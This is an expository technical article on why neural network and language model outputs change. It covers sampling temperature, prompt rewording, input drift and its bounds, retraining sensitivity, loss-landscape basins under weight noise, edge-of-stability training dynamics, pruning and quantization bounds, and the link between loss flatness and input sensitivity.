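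Reasoning models can also get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. Farid gave 18 school maths problems to Qwen3-0.6B, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At T = 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words and ran out of tokens on 13 of the 18 problems. It answered correctly in 28% of runs, compared with 61% at T = 0.6 and 22% at T = 1. Similarly, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, greedy decoding soon settles on one sentence or a short cycle of near-paraphrases, and that sampling delays this.

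### Different words and different answers

Two runs can differ in wording and still reach the same answer, as the MATH500 results suggested. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), researchers ran 500 questions about given texts 50 times each. The wording differed 1% to 7% of the time, but a language model judged the answers equivalent more than 99% of the time. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 did the same test-writing task three times. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, and for 33 of 43 requirements it wrote the same number of valid tests each time, though not necessarily the same tests.

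Final answers are not always this stable. *PromptResponse* (2026) summarizes a study by Atil and colleagues, who ran five models on eight tasks with settings meant to give identical outputs. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. They measured agreement between the raw texts separately from agreement between the extracted answers. Any study of this kind needs to do this because counting differing texts overstates the practical problem, and average accuracy can miss it if as many answers become right as become wrong.

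A small difference has more chances to change the answer in a long conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models remained highly unreliable at temperature 0 and attributed this to small numerical differences compounding over tokens and turns. A user who gets a different reply may also ask a different next question, which makes the conversations diverge further.

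Some variation that looks random comes from a change in the prompt. *Dating the Model* (2026) studied the current date in a system prompt, the text that an operator places before the user's message. When the researchers held the date fixed, the model gave identical outputs in repeated runs.

### Why rewording a prompt is not a small step

A typo or a different layout barely changes a prompt for a reader, but the new prompt can be far from the original in embedding space. *Chaos in reason* notes that the embeddings of different tokens are nearly at right angles. Replacing one embedding with another of the same length therefore moves the vector by about √2 times that length. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two most distant token embeddings are 1.21 apart, according to *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. That is about 3,000 times the perturbation of 0.0004 in the experiment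 with nearly identical runs. A typo can also split a word into more tokens, which shifts the position of every later token.

A different answer to a reworded prompt is weak evidence that the response surface is steep, because a gentle slope can also produce a large change over a long distance. The model has failed to give the same answer to two distant inputs that mean the same thing.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (May 2026) measured how much accuracy such changes cost. It tested three base models, meaning models without further training to follow instructions, on classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. For each task, the researchers took 200 examples and made 200 altered versions of each. Some versions changed only the prompt's format, and others added typos, invisible characters or markup. The researchers kept only tasks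 on which a model scored at least 70% with clean prompts and lost more than 1% with altered ones. The averages below therefore describe tasks already known to be sensitive:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to format changes | 26.2% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| Share of that loss recovered by the remedy | 20.1% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy the remedy cost on clean prompts | 4.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
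| Accuracy lost to text changes | 21.3% | 26.9% | 2.8% |
| Share of that loss recovered by the remedy | 66.4% | 51.1% | 55.2% |
| Accuracy the remedy cost on clean prompts | 16.4% | 12.8% | 1.1% |

The remedy, called debiasing, works because random changes to a prompt often shift the scores in a consistent direction. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is positive, and a question whose correct answer is "yes" scores 1. If changes in format lower the score by 1.5 on average and rarely by less than 1.2, nearly every altered prompt gets the wrong answer. Adding 1.5 to the score corrects this. But the same correction would raise the score of an unaltered prompt from −1 to 0.5, turning a correct "no" into a wrong "yes".

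The researchers therefore also estimated the shift separately for each prompt, using a linear formula based on the model's internal features. The table shows this version's results. Fitting the formula requires pairs of clean and altered prompts but not the correct answers, and applying it takes no extra runs of the model. The share recovered varied greatly between tasks, especially for Llama.

Altered prompts also changed final answers when the model had to generate them. In Qwen, they reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 34 percentage points on GSM-8k (school maths problems) and by 36 points on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions). Correcting the hidden activations at layer 8 recovered 69% of the drop on GSM-8k and 83% of the drop on TriviaQA. The same kind of correction at layer 32 made both drops larger.

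## Do outputs drift when the incoming data change?

Yes, a frozen model's outputs can drift because its inputs do. Rewording a prompt moves the input a long way at once, but a deployed model's inputs often change gradually, for example as sensors age. The inputs then move across a fixed response surface, and how fast the output changes depends on the surface's slope in the direction they move.

If the input at time t is x(t), the chain rule gives

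rate of output change = J(x) · dx/dt

which is the Jacobian times the velocity of the input. Suppose a model has the two outputs 5x₁ and 50x₂, and its input moves 0.1 a day along x₁. The output then moves 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a day. The model's Lipschitz constant is 50, so the global bound allows 50 × 0.1 = 5 a day, ten times as much. If the direction of travel turned just 10° towards x₂, the output would move about 1 a day, twice as fast as before.

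A steep surface causes drift only if the inputs move in a steep direction. Even a gentle slope can cause a lot of drift if the inputs keep moving the same way. For example, an output that rises by 0.5 a day will have risen by 50 after 100 days.

### From one input to a whole population

A deployed model receives many different inputs each day, so we need a distance between the set of old inputs and the set of new ones. The Wasserstein-1 distance W is the smallest average distance we would have to move the old inputs to turn them into the new ones. If the old inputs are 1 and 3 and the new ones are 1.2 and 3.4, the shortest way is to move 1 to 1.2 and 3 to 3.4, so W is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3.

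Moving an input by r changes the output by at most Lr. Averaging over all the moves gives

‖new mean output − old mean output‖ ≤ L · W

With L = 5 and W = 0.3, the mean output moves by at most 1.5. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) defines W equivalently as the largest change in the mean that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can show. Some function therefore reaches the bound, but a particular network may stay far below it. Outputs can also drift without changing the mean, for example if half of them rise by 1 and the other half fall by 1.

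Estimating W from samples is hard when the data have many dimensions. Two random points from a standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions are typically about 12 apart, so two samples from the same distribution look far apart even with the best pairing. This error shrinks only like N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*), so halving it in 70 dimensions takes about 10²¹ times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each dataset in half, measuring how far apart the two halves appear, and subtracting that from the result, using squared distances. Without such a correction, a monitoring system could report a large shift when the distribution hasn't changed.

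### Smoothing along the expected drift

Since only the slope along the path matters, a developer could try to flatten the surface in just those directions. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, develops this idea for the average loss r(t) of a frozen model. If time runs from 0 to 1, a standard result called the Poincaré inequality limits how much the loss varies over the deployment:

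variance of r ≤ (1/π²) ∫₀¹ r′(t)² dt

For a loss that rises steadily from 0 to 1, the variance is 0.083 and the bound is 0.101. The next step assumes that each input keeps its correct label as it moves, so the loss changes only through the model's scores. If a unit change in the scores changes the loss by at most β, then

variance of r ≤ (β²/π²) ∫₀¹ E‖J(x) · dx/dt‖² dt

where E averages over the inputs. To make the right-hand side small, Landers adds a training penalty on the squared slope in the expected drift directions. The more usual penalty applies to all directions equally. In a simulation with one known drift direction, the variance of the loss was 0.0033 with ordinary training, 0.0004 with the usual penalty and 0.0002 with the directional one. A 20° error in the direction raised the variance by 39%, and an error of 90° raised it about 30-fold.

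The main test used real measurements from 16 gas sensors, collected in ten batches over three years. The task was to identify which of five gases was present from 128 features. Landers trained classifiers on batches 1 and 2, chose the settings on batches 3 to 5, and froze the models for batches 6 to 10. To estimate the drift directions, Landers removed the effect of each gas's concentration from the first five batches and took the four differences between consecutive batch averages. These differences give a rank-4 basis, meaning that they span four of the 128 dimensions. The results are averages over ten random seeds, except that the second row averages over ten random choices of directions:

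| Slope penalty | Cross-entropy | Variance between batches | Cross-entropy in last batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.646 | 3.01 | 57.6% |
| Four random directions | 2.12 | 0.621 | 2.96 | 57.4% |
| Four drift directions | 1.24 | 0.340 | 1.95 | 68.0% |
| All directions equally | 1.27 | 0.021 | 1.14 | 50.3% |
| Drift directions, with a penalty 1,000 times weaker elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.179 | 1.49 | 66.0% |
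| Drift directions, with a penalty 33 times weaker elsewhere | 0.97 | 0.043 | 1.09 | 60.0% |

Penalizing four random directions hardly helped, so the choice of directions mattered. But the estimated directions were incomplete, since a basis built from the first five batches can miss how the sensors age later. Adding a very weak penalty in the other directions lowered the cross-entropy and its variance in all ten seeds, but accuracy fell by two percentage points.

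The penalties may have made the loss steadier partly by making the scores less confident. A model that gives each gas a probability of 20% has a cross-entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, in every batch, so its loss doesn't vary. The unpenalized model was right 58% of the time but had a higher cross-entropy than this, so it must have been very confident in some of its wrong answers. Penalizing all directions equally made the loss steadiest but reduced accuracy. Lower confidence can't explain the accuracy gained from the drift-direction penalty, because shrinking all the scores leaves the top choice unchanged.

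The method worked less well on air-quality sensors. When Landers estimated the directions from the deployment data, which a developer wouldn't have in advance, the penalty reduced both the error and its variance in 9 of 10 seeds. With directions estimated beforehand, it reduced the error in 7 seeds and the variance in only 4. Including the weather measurements when estimating the directions increased the average error, probably because the penalty then suppressed useful information. In a third study, on electricity demand, random directions worked about as well as estimated ones.

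### A steady model can become wrong

Whether a model's outputs drift is not enough to tell whether they are correct. A model that forecasts electricity demand should change its forecast as the weather gets hotter. Researchers call this kind of change in the inputs covariate shift. If many households then install solar panels, a model that isn't retrained still gives the same forecast for the same weather, but the forecast is now wrong. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

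Even without concept shift, a model with a flat response surface can lose accuracy when its inputs change. Suppose the correct answer is always y = x and the model always outputs 0. As the input moves from 0 to 1, the output stays the same but the error rises from 0 to 1. Anjidani and colleagues bound the change in a fixed model's average loss by L · W, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the input for a fixed label. In this example, the loss for a fixed label doesn't depend on the input, so the bound would allow no change in average loss. The bound therefore requires the assumption that the correct label doesn't vary as the input moves.

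Landers tested what happens when that assumption fails. In one simulation, the chance that the correct label was 1 rose from 73% to 99% as the input moved. Directional smoothing made the output almost constant, but the loss still had a variance of 0.0055, compared with 0.00000006 when the chance stayed at 73%. The bound based on the Jacobian alone failed in all 400 smoothed runs in which the chance varied, while a version with an added term for the labels held. The variation wasn't necessarily harmful. A model that always predicts 73% has almost the same loss variance here, and its loss falls from 0.58 to 0.32 because label 1 becomes more common.

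Chen and Xia prove a bound that keeps the two effects apart:

new error ≤ old error + L · L₁ · (input shift) + L₂ · (label shift)

L is the model's Lipschitz constant, and L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction and with the label. The input shift is W plus a small correction. The label shift is the average difference between the labels of old inputs and those of the nearby new inputs paired with them. In the example with y = x, the terms on the right are 0, 0 and 1, which gives the correct error. A smoother model reduces only the middle term.

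They applied the bound to data from a contest in which entrants predicted the heat stability of enzymes from unfamiliar families. The label shift between families was large, and they concluded that it caused the contestants' models to fail. Their estimate compares individual labels, so noise in the labels can inflate it. But if they are right, smoothing the models would have helped little.

### Retraining on slightly different data

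Developers often respond to drift by retraining the model, which changes the response surface itself. In simple models, a small change in the data may hardly matter. Anjidani and colleagues analyze ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalizing large weights. If the true weight is 1, the inputs have variance 1 and the penalty has strength 1, moving the average input from 0 to 0.1 changes the fitted weight from 0.5 to 0.5025, and moving it to 0.2 changes the weight to 0.5098. The effect grows with the square of the shift. Their bound on this change grows in proportion to the shift, so it is very loose for small shifts, although they describe its scaling as sharp.

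Deep networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the data equally well. *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2024) therefore studies how the whole set of solutions moves when the data change. The simplest example is the network w₁w₂x, trained on an input of 1 with label 2 and an input of 2 with label 4. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fits perfectly. These pairs form a curve, and moving along it, for example from (1, 2) to (2, 1), changes the weights but not the output. If the inputs shrink to 0.8 and 1.6 while the labels stay the same, the solutions move to the curve w₁w₂ = 2.5. The shortest move from (1, 2) to the new curve is about 0.22, roughly half the distance the data moved.

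They call the solution set "Lipschitz-like" if there is a finite κ such that, after a small change of length r in the data, every new solution near the original weights is within κr of some old solution, and every old solution near those weights is within κr of some new one. They prove this property for each layer of a fully connected ReLU network trained with squared error, assuming that only the inputs change, that the network fits its training data exactly, and that a certain matrix of second derivatives has full rank.

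These conditions are hard to satisfy together. When a network fits n examples exactly, each example contributes only one direction to that matrix, so its rank is at most n. Full rank requires one direction per weight, so the matrix can't have full rank if the network has more weights than examples. Even in the two-weight case, the matrix lacks full rank because both data points contribute the same direction.

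Without such a condition, the solution set can change abruptly. Suppose a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ must output 1 for two identical inputs, both (1, 0). Any weights with w₁ = 1 work, so w₂ could be 5. If one input changes to (1, ε), then w₂ must be exactly 0, however small ε is. The model's output for the input (0, 1) would drop from 5 to 0. (Gradient descent would take a very long time to get there when ε is tiny, so actual retraining might show no such jump.)

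Wang and colleagues also tested a method for estimating new solutions without retraining, using ResNet56 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They changed ten images in the direction that raised the loss. When the changes were 0.2% of the images' size, the estimated weights cut the loss on those images from 0.0045 to 0.00006. When the changes were 2%, the loss fell only from 3.35 to 1.9. In the ten-image test, retraining moved the weights by 0.005% of their size, while the estimate moved them by 0.019%. The method can therefore produce weights that fit the new data, but not necessarily the ones retraining would reach.

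Predicting what retraining will do requires following the training process. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the metagradient, which is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to the importance given to each training example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used it to predict the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data. With the random seed and data order fixed, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. The method requires a training process that responds smoothly to the data, and they note that many standard ones do not.

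The prediction can also fail over a long run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% for each training step it covered. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Removing training data could not change the loss by that much, so a linear prediction must break down long before then. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining results was only about 0.2. In a larger model, the correlation over 100-step stretches of training was 0.86 to 0.99.

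The individual pieces of data that mattered most also depended on the run, with almost no agreement between seeds. The effects of whole categories were more consistent. In all the runs Lee and colleagues compared, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were overrepresented among the pieces with the largest effects, both helpful and harmful. When they removed all the worked examples partway through training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random.

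## What happens when the weights are moved?

Retraining, fine-tuning and compression all move a network's weights. The effect depends far more on the direction of the move than on its length. In a language model with 7 billion weights, random noise of total length about 84 left the scores on four benchmarks almost unchanged, but a change chosen to do harm ruined the same scores at the smallest length tested. The usual plots of the loss surface do not show this difference.

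### Drawing a surface with billions of dimensions

A picture of the loss surface shows a slice of it. We start from the trained weights w, choose two directions d₁ and d₂ in weight space, and plot the loss at w + a·d₁ + b·d₂ for a grid of values of a and b. Many authors choose the directions at random.

*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) plotted the loss surface of a 56-layer image classifier with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. The surface looked like a smooth bowl with the connections and jagged without them.

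Such pictures can mislead because different weights can give the same network. If we multiply one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divide the next by 10, the output stays the same, but a step of length 1 becomes small relative to the first layer's weights and large relative to the second's. Li and colleagues trained a classifier with small and large batches. Without weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, the large-batch minimum looked sharper than the small-batch one. With weight decay, it looked flatter, although small batches gave the lower test error both times. The differences in sharpness mostly reflected the size of the weights. To correct for this, they scaled each part of a random direction to match the size of the weights it changes. The large-batch minima then looked slightly sharper in both cases.

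A second problem, which scaling doesn't solve, is that a random slice shows roughly the average curvature over all directions. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) gives the example of a saddle with 1,000 directions that curve upwards and 900 that curve downwards. If every curvature has size 1, the average is only 100/1,900, or about 0.05, but about 95% of random lines through the saddle curve upwards. The picture therefore usually looks like the bottom of a bowl, even though the loss falls in 900 directions.

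Averaging curvature over all directions almost completely hides a single sharp one. With 7 billion weights, a curvature of one million in one direction and zero in all others averages 0.00014. Böttcher and Wheeler therefore recommend drawing the slice along the Hessian's directions of most positive and most negative curvature.

### Basins in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) drew slices for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They plotted benchmark scores rather than the usual loss, using MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths), HumanEval (programming) and AdvBench (refusing harmful requests).

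When the weights were moved in random directions, the scores stayed almost constant for some distance and then fell sharply. The flat part is called a basin. Qwen2.5-7B's maths score stayed at 0.84 until the noise in each weight had a standard deviation of 0.0015. Its programming score started at 0.88 and was still 0.86 at a standard deviation of 0.002, but fell to 0.74 at 0.004 and to 0 at 0.006. These standard deviations are small only because they describe the noise in a single weight. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251.

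Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction in which to move the weights by repeatedly following the gradient of the loss. Every score collapsed at the first step they plotted. As with adversarial examples, a few very harmful directions can exist among billions of harmless ones, and random noise will almost never point in one of them.

Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developers' long-context version behaved much like a random one. The basin was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, so some fine-tuning leaves the basin quickly.

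Distance is a poor test of whether a fine-tuned model is still in the basin. Chen and colleagues count a model as inside if its weights have moved less than 251, but they measured that radius in random directions. A much shorter move in a worse direction can take the model out of the basin.

Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Width here is measured as noise per weight. Because the 32-billion-parameter model also has more weights, the total length of the noise vector that fits within its basin is about four times as great.

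### How many directions are safe?

Each picture shows only one or two random directions, but a modest sample can support a claim about directions in general. Suppose 30 random directions all leave a score unchanged. If only 85% of all directions did so, this result would occur less than 1% of the time, so we can be 99% confident that the true share is higher, regardless of the number of dimensions.

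With a sample of 100,000, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. At 0.02, the share was above 65%.

The scale of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. The same model's programming score had already fallen to 0 at 0.006, and their description of the test mentions scales only up to 0.003. Refusals may survive more noise than programming does, but the scale could also be an error. Either way, the result covers one model and one benchmark, and it leaves out some directions, including the worst ones.

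### Does the flat floor come from the scoring?

A right-or-wrong score can stay the same while the model's probabilities change. If noise lowers the probability of the correct token from 95% to 60%, greedy decoding still picks it, so the score stays at 1 even though the cross-entropy rises from 0.05 to 0.51. The score drops only when another token becomes more probable than the correct one.

Chen and colleagues agree that the surface is smooth when they measure likelihood instead of correct answers, and their figures for a small GPT-2 model show this. Its loss was 3.05 without noise, 3.07 at a noise scale of 0.005, 3.13 at 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02 and 6.08 at 0.03. At first, doubling the noise roughly quadruples the rise in loss, as it would on a quadratic surface.

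They reply that the basin reflects more than the most likely token staying the same. They added noise of 0.01 to Qwen2.5-7B's weights nine times and gave it the same harmful request each time, with greedy decoding. The wording of the response changed, so the noise had changed some of the chosen tokens, but the model refused every time.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But a refusal can take many forms, and scoring them all the same also creates a flat region. One prompt can't show how often the meaning survives when the words change, especially in tasks with only one correct answer. The basin is therefore good evidence that scores are stable, which is often what users care about, but not that the loss surface itself has a flat floor.

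### When a training step overshoots

Training moves the weights many times, and each move depends on the last. Near a minimum, the loss along a direction with curvature c is about ½cq², where q is the distance from the minimum. Its slope is cq, so a gradient step of size s changes q to

q − s·cq = (1 − sc)q

Each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − sc, where s is the step size and c is the curvature. With s = 0.1 and c = 5, each step halves the distance. With c = 15, each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. With c = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so the distance grows by 10% at every step. The distance grows whenever c exceeds 2/s, which is 20 here.

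According to Farid, Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness typically rises during training until it is at about this threshold of 2/s, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. They called this the edge of stability.

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves that the curvature along the steps has to gather near 2/s if training keeps moving. If d is one step and c̄ is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by exactly

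½‖d‖² (c̄ − 2/s)

Summing this over all steps gives the total change in the loss. If the loss stays bounded while the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the average of c̄, weighted by ‖d‖², must approach 2/s. A run that settles into a low-curvature minimum takes ever smaller steps, so the theorem doesn't require its curvature to rise to 2/s.

### A loss spike with two weights

The smallest example of a loss spike uses the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its minima form a valley along w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². This curvature is 2 at the minimum (1, 1) and 4.25 at the minimum (2, ½).

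Farid ran gradient descent on this loss with s = 0.95, for which the threshold is 2.11. The run started near (1.6, 0.4), where the curvature is 2.74 and the product is about 0.64. The first step overshot, raising the product to about 1.65, and the second lowered it to about −0.14. Over these two steps the loss rose from 0.064 to 0.66.

The spike ends because the swings make the two weights more equal. Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − s²e², where s is the step size and e is the current error, w₁w₂ − 1. The large errors take this difference from about 2.4 to −0.2 in three steps. The weights are then in the flattest part of the valley, and the run settles at a curvature of 2.01, just below the threshold.

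Loss spikes also occur in large training runs, but it isn't known whether they have the same cause. Farid lists other proposed causes, including growing attention scores and the behaviour of Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's step.

### Sharpness and the step that training takes

Farid also trained a one-block transformer by gradient descent on its full dataset, using 56 step sizes between 0.02 and 4 and three random seeds. With each seed, training succeeded at 48 of the step sizes. The final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/s, where s is the step size, with a median of 1.07, and the weights didn't settle in any of the runs. The limit on trainable step sizes was irregular. With one seed, training diverged at a step size of 1.68 but not at 2.47.

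In 26 of these runs, Farid measured the curvature in more detail. Between two and six Hessian eigenvalues were above 2/s at every step, and the largest was 5% to 14% above it. But the average curvature along the steps matched 2/s to within 0.2%, as the theorem predicts.

The loss can fall even when the curvature in one direction is above the threshold, because a step usually mixes sharp and gentle directions. Suppose the step size s is 0.1, so the threshold is 2/s = 20, and the gradient has equal components along directions with curvatures of 30 and 5. The curvature along the step is 17.5, so the loss falls. *The Road Taken* (2026) therefore defines the edge of stability by the step the optimizer takes. It divides the loss added by curvature along that step by the drop that the slope alone would give, and the loss falls when this ratio is below 1.

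The same idea can be used to measure curvature in large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) divides 2 by the smallest step size along the current update that would make the loss rise. Finding that step size usually takes only five or six forward passes. In OLMo-2 7B, the resulting "critical sharpness" fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the shorter stage after it.

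The step size was falling for most of that time, which raises the threshold 2/s and allows the sharpness to grow. The sharpness of a finished model may therefore depend on its learning-rate schedule as well as its data and architecture.

Kalra and colleagues also measured how large a fine-tuning step can be before it raises the loss on the original pre-training data. This defines a basin by loss rather than by right-or-wrong scoring. They computed the updates that OLMo-2 7B would get from different mixtures of maths and pre-training web text, without changing its weights. With mostly maths, the pre-training loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. A mixture with about 70% web text allowed the largest step without raising any of the losses.

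In a separate experiment, the model was trained on a billion tokens with different data mixtures and step sizes. Maths scores generally improved most when the model left the pre-training basin, while MMLU scores held up best inside it. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the 70% suggested by the curvature. Leaving a basin isn't always a failure, since a model may have to give up some performance on old tasks to learn a new one.

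### What can be guaranteed when weights change?

A guarantee has to cover the worst direction, which makes it much weaker than the measurements in random ones. Chen and colleagues prove one for a model that adds fresh random noise of scale σ to its weights each time it runs. If its average score is p, then after any move of length r, the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of length 0.003 lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61, and a move of 0.01 lowers it to 0.02. All the fine-tuning in their examples moved the weights further than that, so the guarantee says almost nothing about it. The noise itself has a length of 251, but its direction is random.

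Compression changes the weights in a more restricted way. Quantization rounds them to fewer digits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. For ReLU networks, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, bound the effect by following paths from the inputs to the outputs. The value of a path is the product of the weights along it. If no input value is larger than 1 in size and no weight changes sign, then

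total change in the outputs ≤ sum over all paths of |old value − new value|

For larger inputs, the right-hand side grows in proportion to the largest input value. For example, the network 3.4·max(0, 2.3x) has a single path, with value 3.4 × 2.3 = 7.82. Rounding both weights down gives 3·max(0, 2x), with a path value of 6. The bound is 7.82 − 6 = 1.82, exactly the change in output at x = 1.

The sign condition is necessary. The functions max(0, x) and −max(0, −x) have path values 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1), both equal to 1, so the sum would be 0 even though their outputs at x = 1 are 1 and 0. Pruning and ordinary rounding satisfy the condition because they never turn a positive weight negative or the reverse.

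A deep network has too many paths to list, but if every weight shrinks or stays the same, the sum equals the old total of the paths' absolute values minus the new total. Computing each total takes only one run of a modified network. This works for pruning and rounding towards zero. Rounding to the nearest value makes some weights grow and others shrink, so the difference between the totals can be too small to serve as a guarantee.

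The bound also suggests which weights to prune. Suppose one neuron has an incoming weight of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 100, and another has weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Pruning by size removes the 0.01 first and can change the output by 1. Removing either weight of the second neuron changes it by at most 0.06. Gonon and colleagues tested pruning by path value on ResNet-18, removing 10% to 80% of the weights and then retraining the rest. It matched the accuracy of pruning by size. When they first rescaled the neurons without changing the network's function, pruning by size lost a lot of accuracy, while the path method chose the same weights as before. Because they retrained the network, the test doesn't show how closely the bound predicts the change in output immediately after pruning.

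The path bound can be very loose in deep networks because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative paths. It also doesn't cover attention, so it gives no guarantee for transformers. For a language model, the basin measurements offer a rough estimate instead. Rounding weights to a grid with a spacing of 0.0035 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.001, and random noise of that size barely affected Qwen2.5-7B's scores. But rounding errors depend on the weights and aren't random, so a developer still has to test the rounded model.

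## Does a flat loss surface make the outputs stable?

A flat loss surface can make a network's outputs stable near its training examples, but it doesn't rule out adversarial examples. In the one-weight model wx, the loss surface could be steep while the response surface was gentle, or the reverse. The two surfaces are still connected, because a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights.

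### The first-layer inequality

Let W be the first layer's weight matrix. The rest of the network receives only the product Wx. For a network with one output, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to Wx. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the matrix gxᵀ, whose length is ‖g‖·‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀg, whose length is at most ‖W‖·‖g‖. Combining the two eliminates g:

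‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖

If ‖W‖ = 2, ‖x‖ = 10 and the weight gradient has length 5, the response surface has a slope of at most 1 at x. The inequality holds because a weight change can imitate any input change δ:

W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²) x

If no small change to W moves the output at x, no small change to x can move it either.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this inequality to connect the input slope to sharpness. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. For the loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative along one weight is the squared slope of f plus (f − y) times the second derivative of f. If the network fits every training example exactly, f − y is zero and only the squared slope remains. The trace is then the average squared length of the weight gradient, so

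average of ‖∇ₓf‖² over the training inputs ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · trace

For the model wx, the two sides are equal. With x = 0.01 and w = 100, the trace is only 0.0001, but the factor in front of it is 10⁸, and together they give the correct slope of 100. A flat minimum therefore guarantees a small slope only if this factor is moderate.

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with various step sizes and batch sizes. The typical weight gradient and the typical input gradient were strongly correlated. Larger steps and smaller batches tended to make both gradients smaller. The norm of the first layer in the Fashion-MNIST network rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 training steps and was nearly constant by the end, so the factor didn't become very large.

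The bound applies only at the training inputs. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby inputs by assuming that the weight gradient doesn't grow much when the weights move slightly.

### Why the factor in front matters

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, point out that the inequality doesn't explain these correlations by itself, because the factor can vary more than the sharpness does. One very small training input can make the factor very large. Suppose 99 inputs have length 10 and one has length 0.1. The smallest length gives 1/‖x‖² = 100, but the average of 1/‖x‖² over all the inputs is 1.01. They prove a bound on the average slope that uses this average instead of the smallest length.

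Even the improved bound sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the measured sensitivity. The sensitivity still correlated positively with sharpness, so they attributed the mismatch to the factor containing the first-layer weights. They then applied the inequality to every linear layer and added up the output's sensitivity to each layer's input. This total correlated positively with its bound in all their settings. They also report a positive correlation between versions of both measures that correct for the size of the weights, across 181 pretrained vision transformers.

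These results rely on squared error. With cross-entropy, just scaling up a network's scores can make its minimum look flatter. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated sharpness for the vision transformers as if the loss were squared error, although the models were trained with cross-entropy.

### One function, many sharpness values

The main objection to using sharpness is that it can change while the network's function stays the same. Take f(x) = abx, where b is the first-layer weight and a is the second, and use the loss ½(f − y)² at x = y = 1. Any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly, and the Hessian's trace is a² + b²:

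| a | b | Slope of the response | Trace | First-layer bound on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 1.00005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100.01 | about 100 |

All three rows describe the same function, so their outputs and adversarial examples are the same, yet one minimum is 50 times as flat as the other two. The bound is tighter at the sharp minimum (10, 0.1) than at the flat one.

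A sharp minimum is therefore no evidence of a steep response, because rescaling can make a gentle function look sharp. But there is a limit to how flat rescaling can make a steep function look. Since a² + b² is never less than 2ab, the slope in this example can't exceed half the trace.

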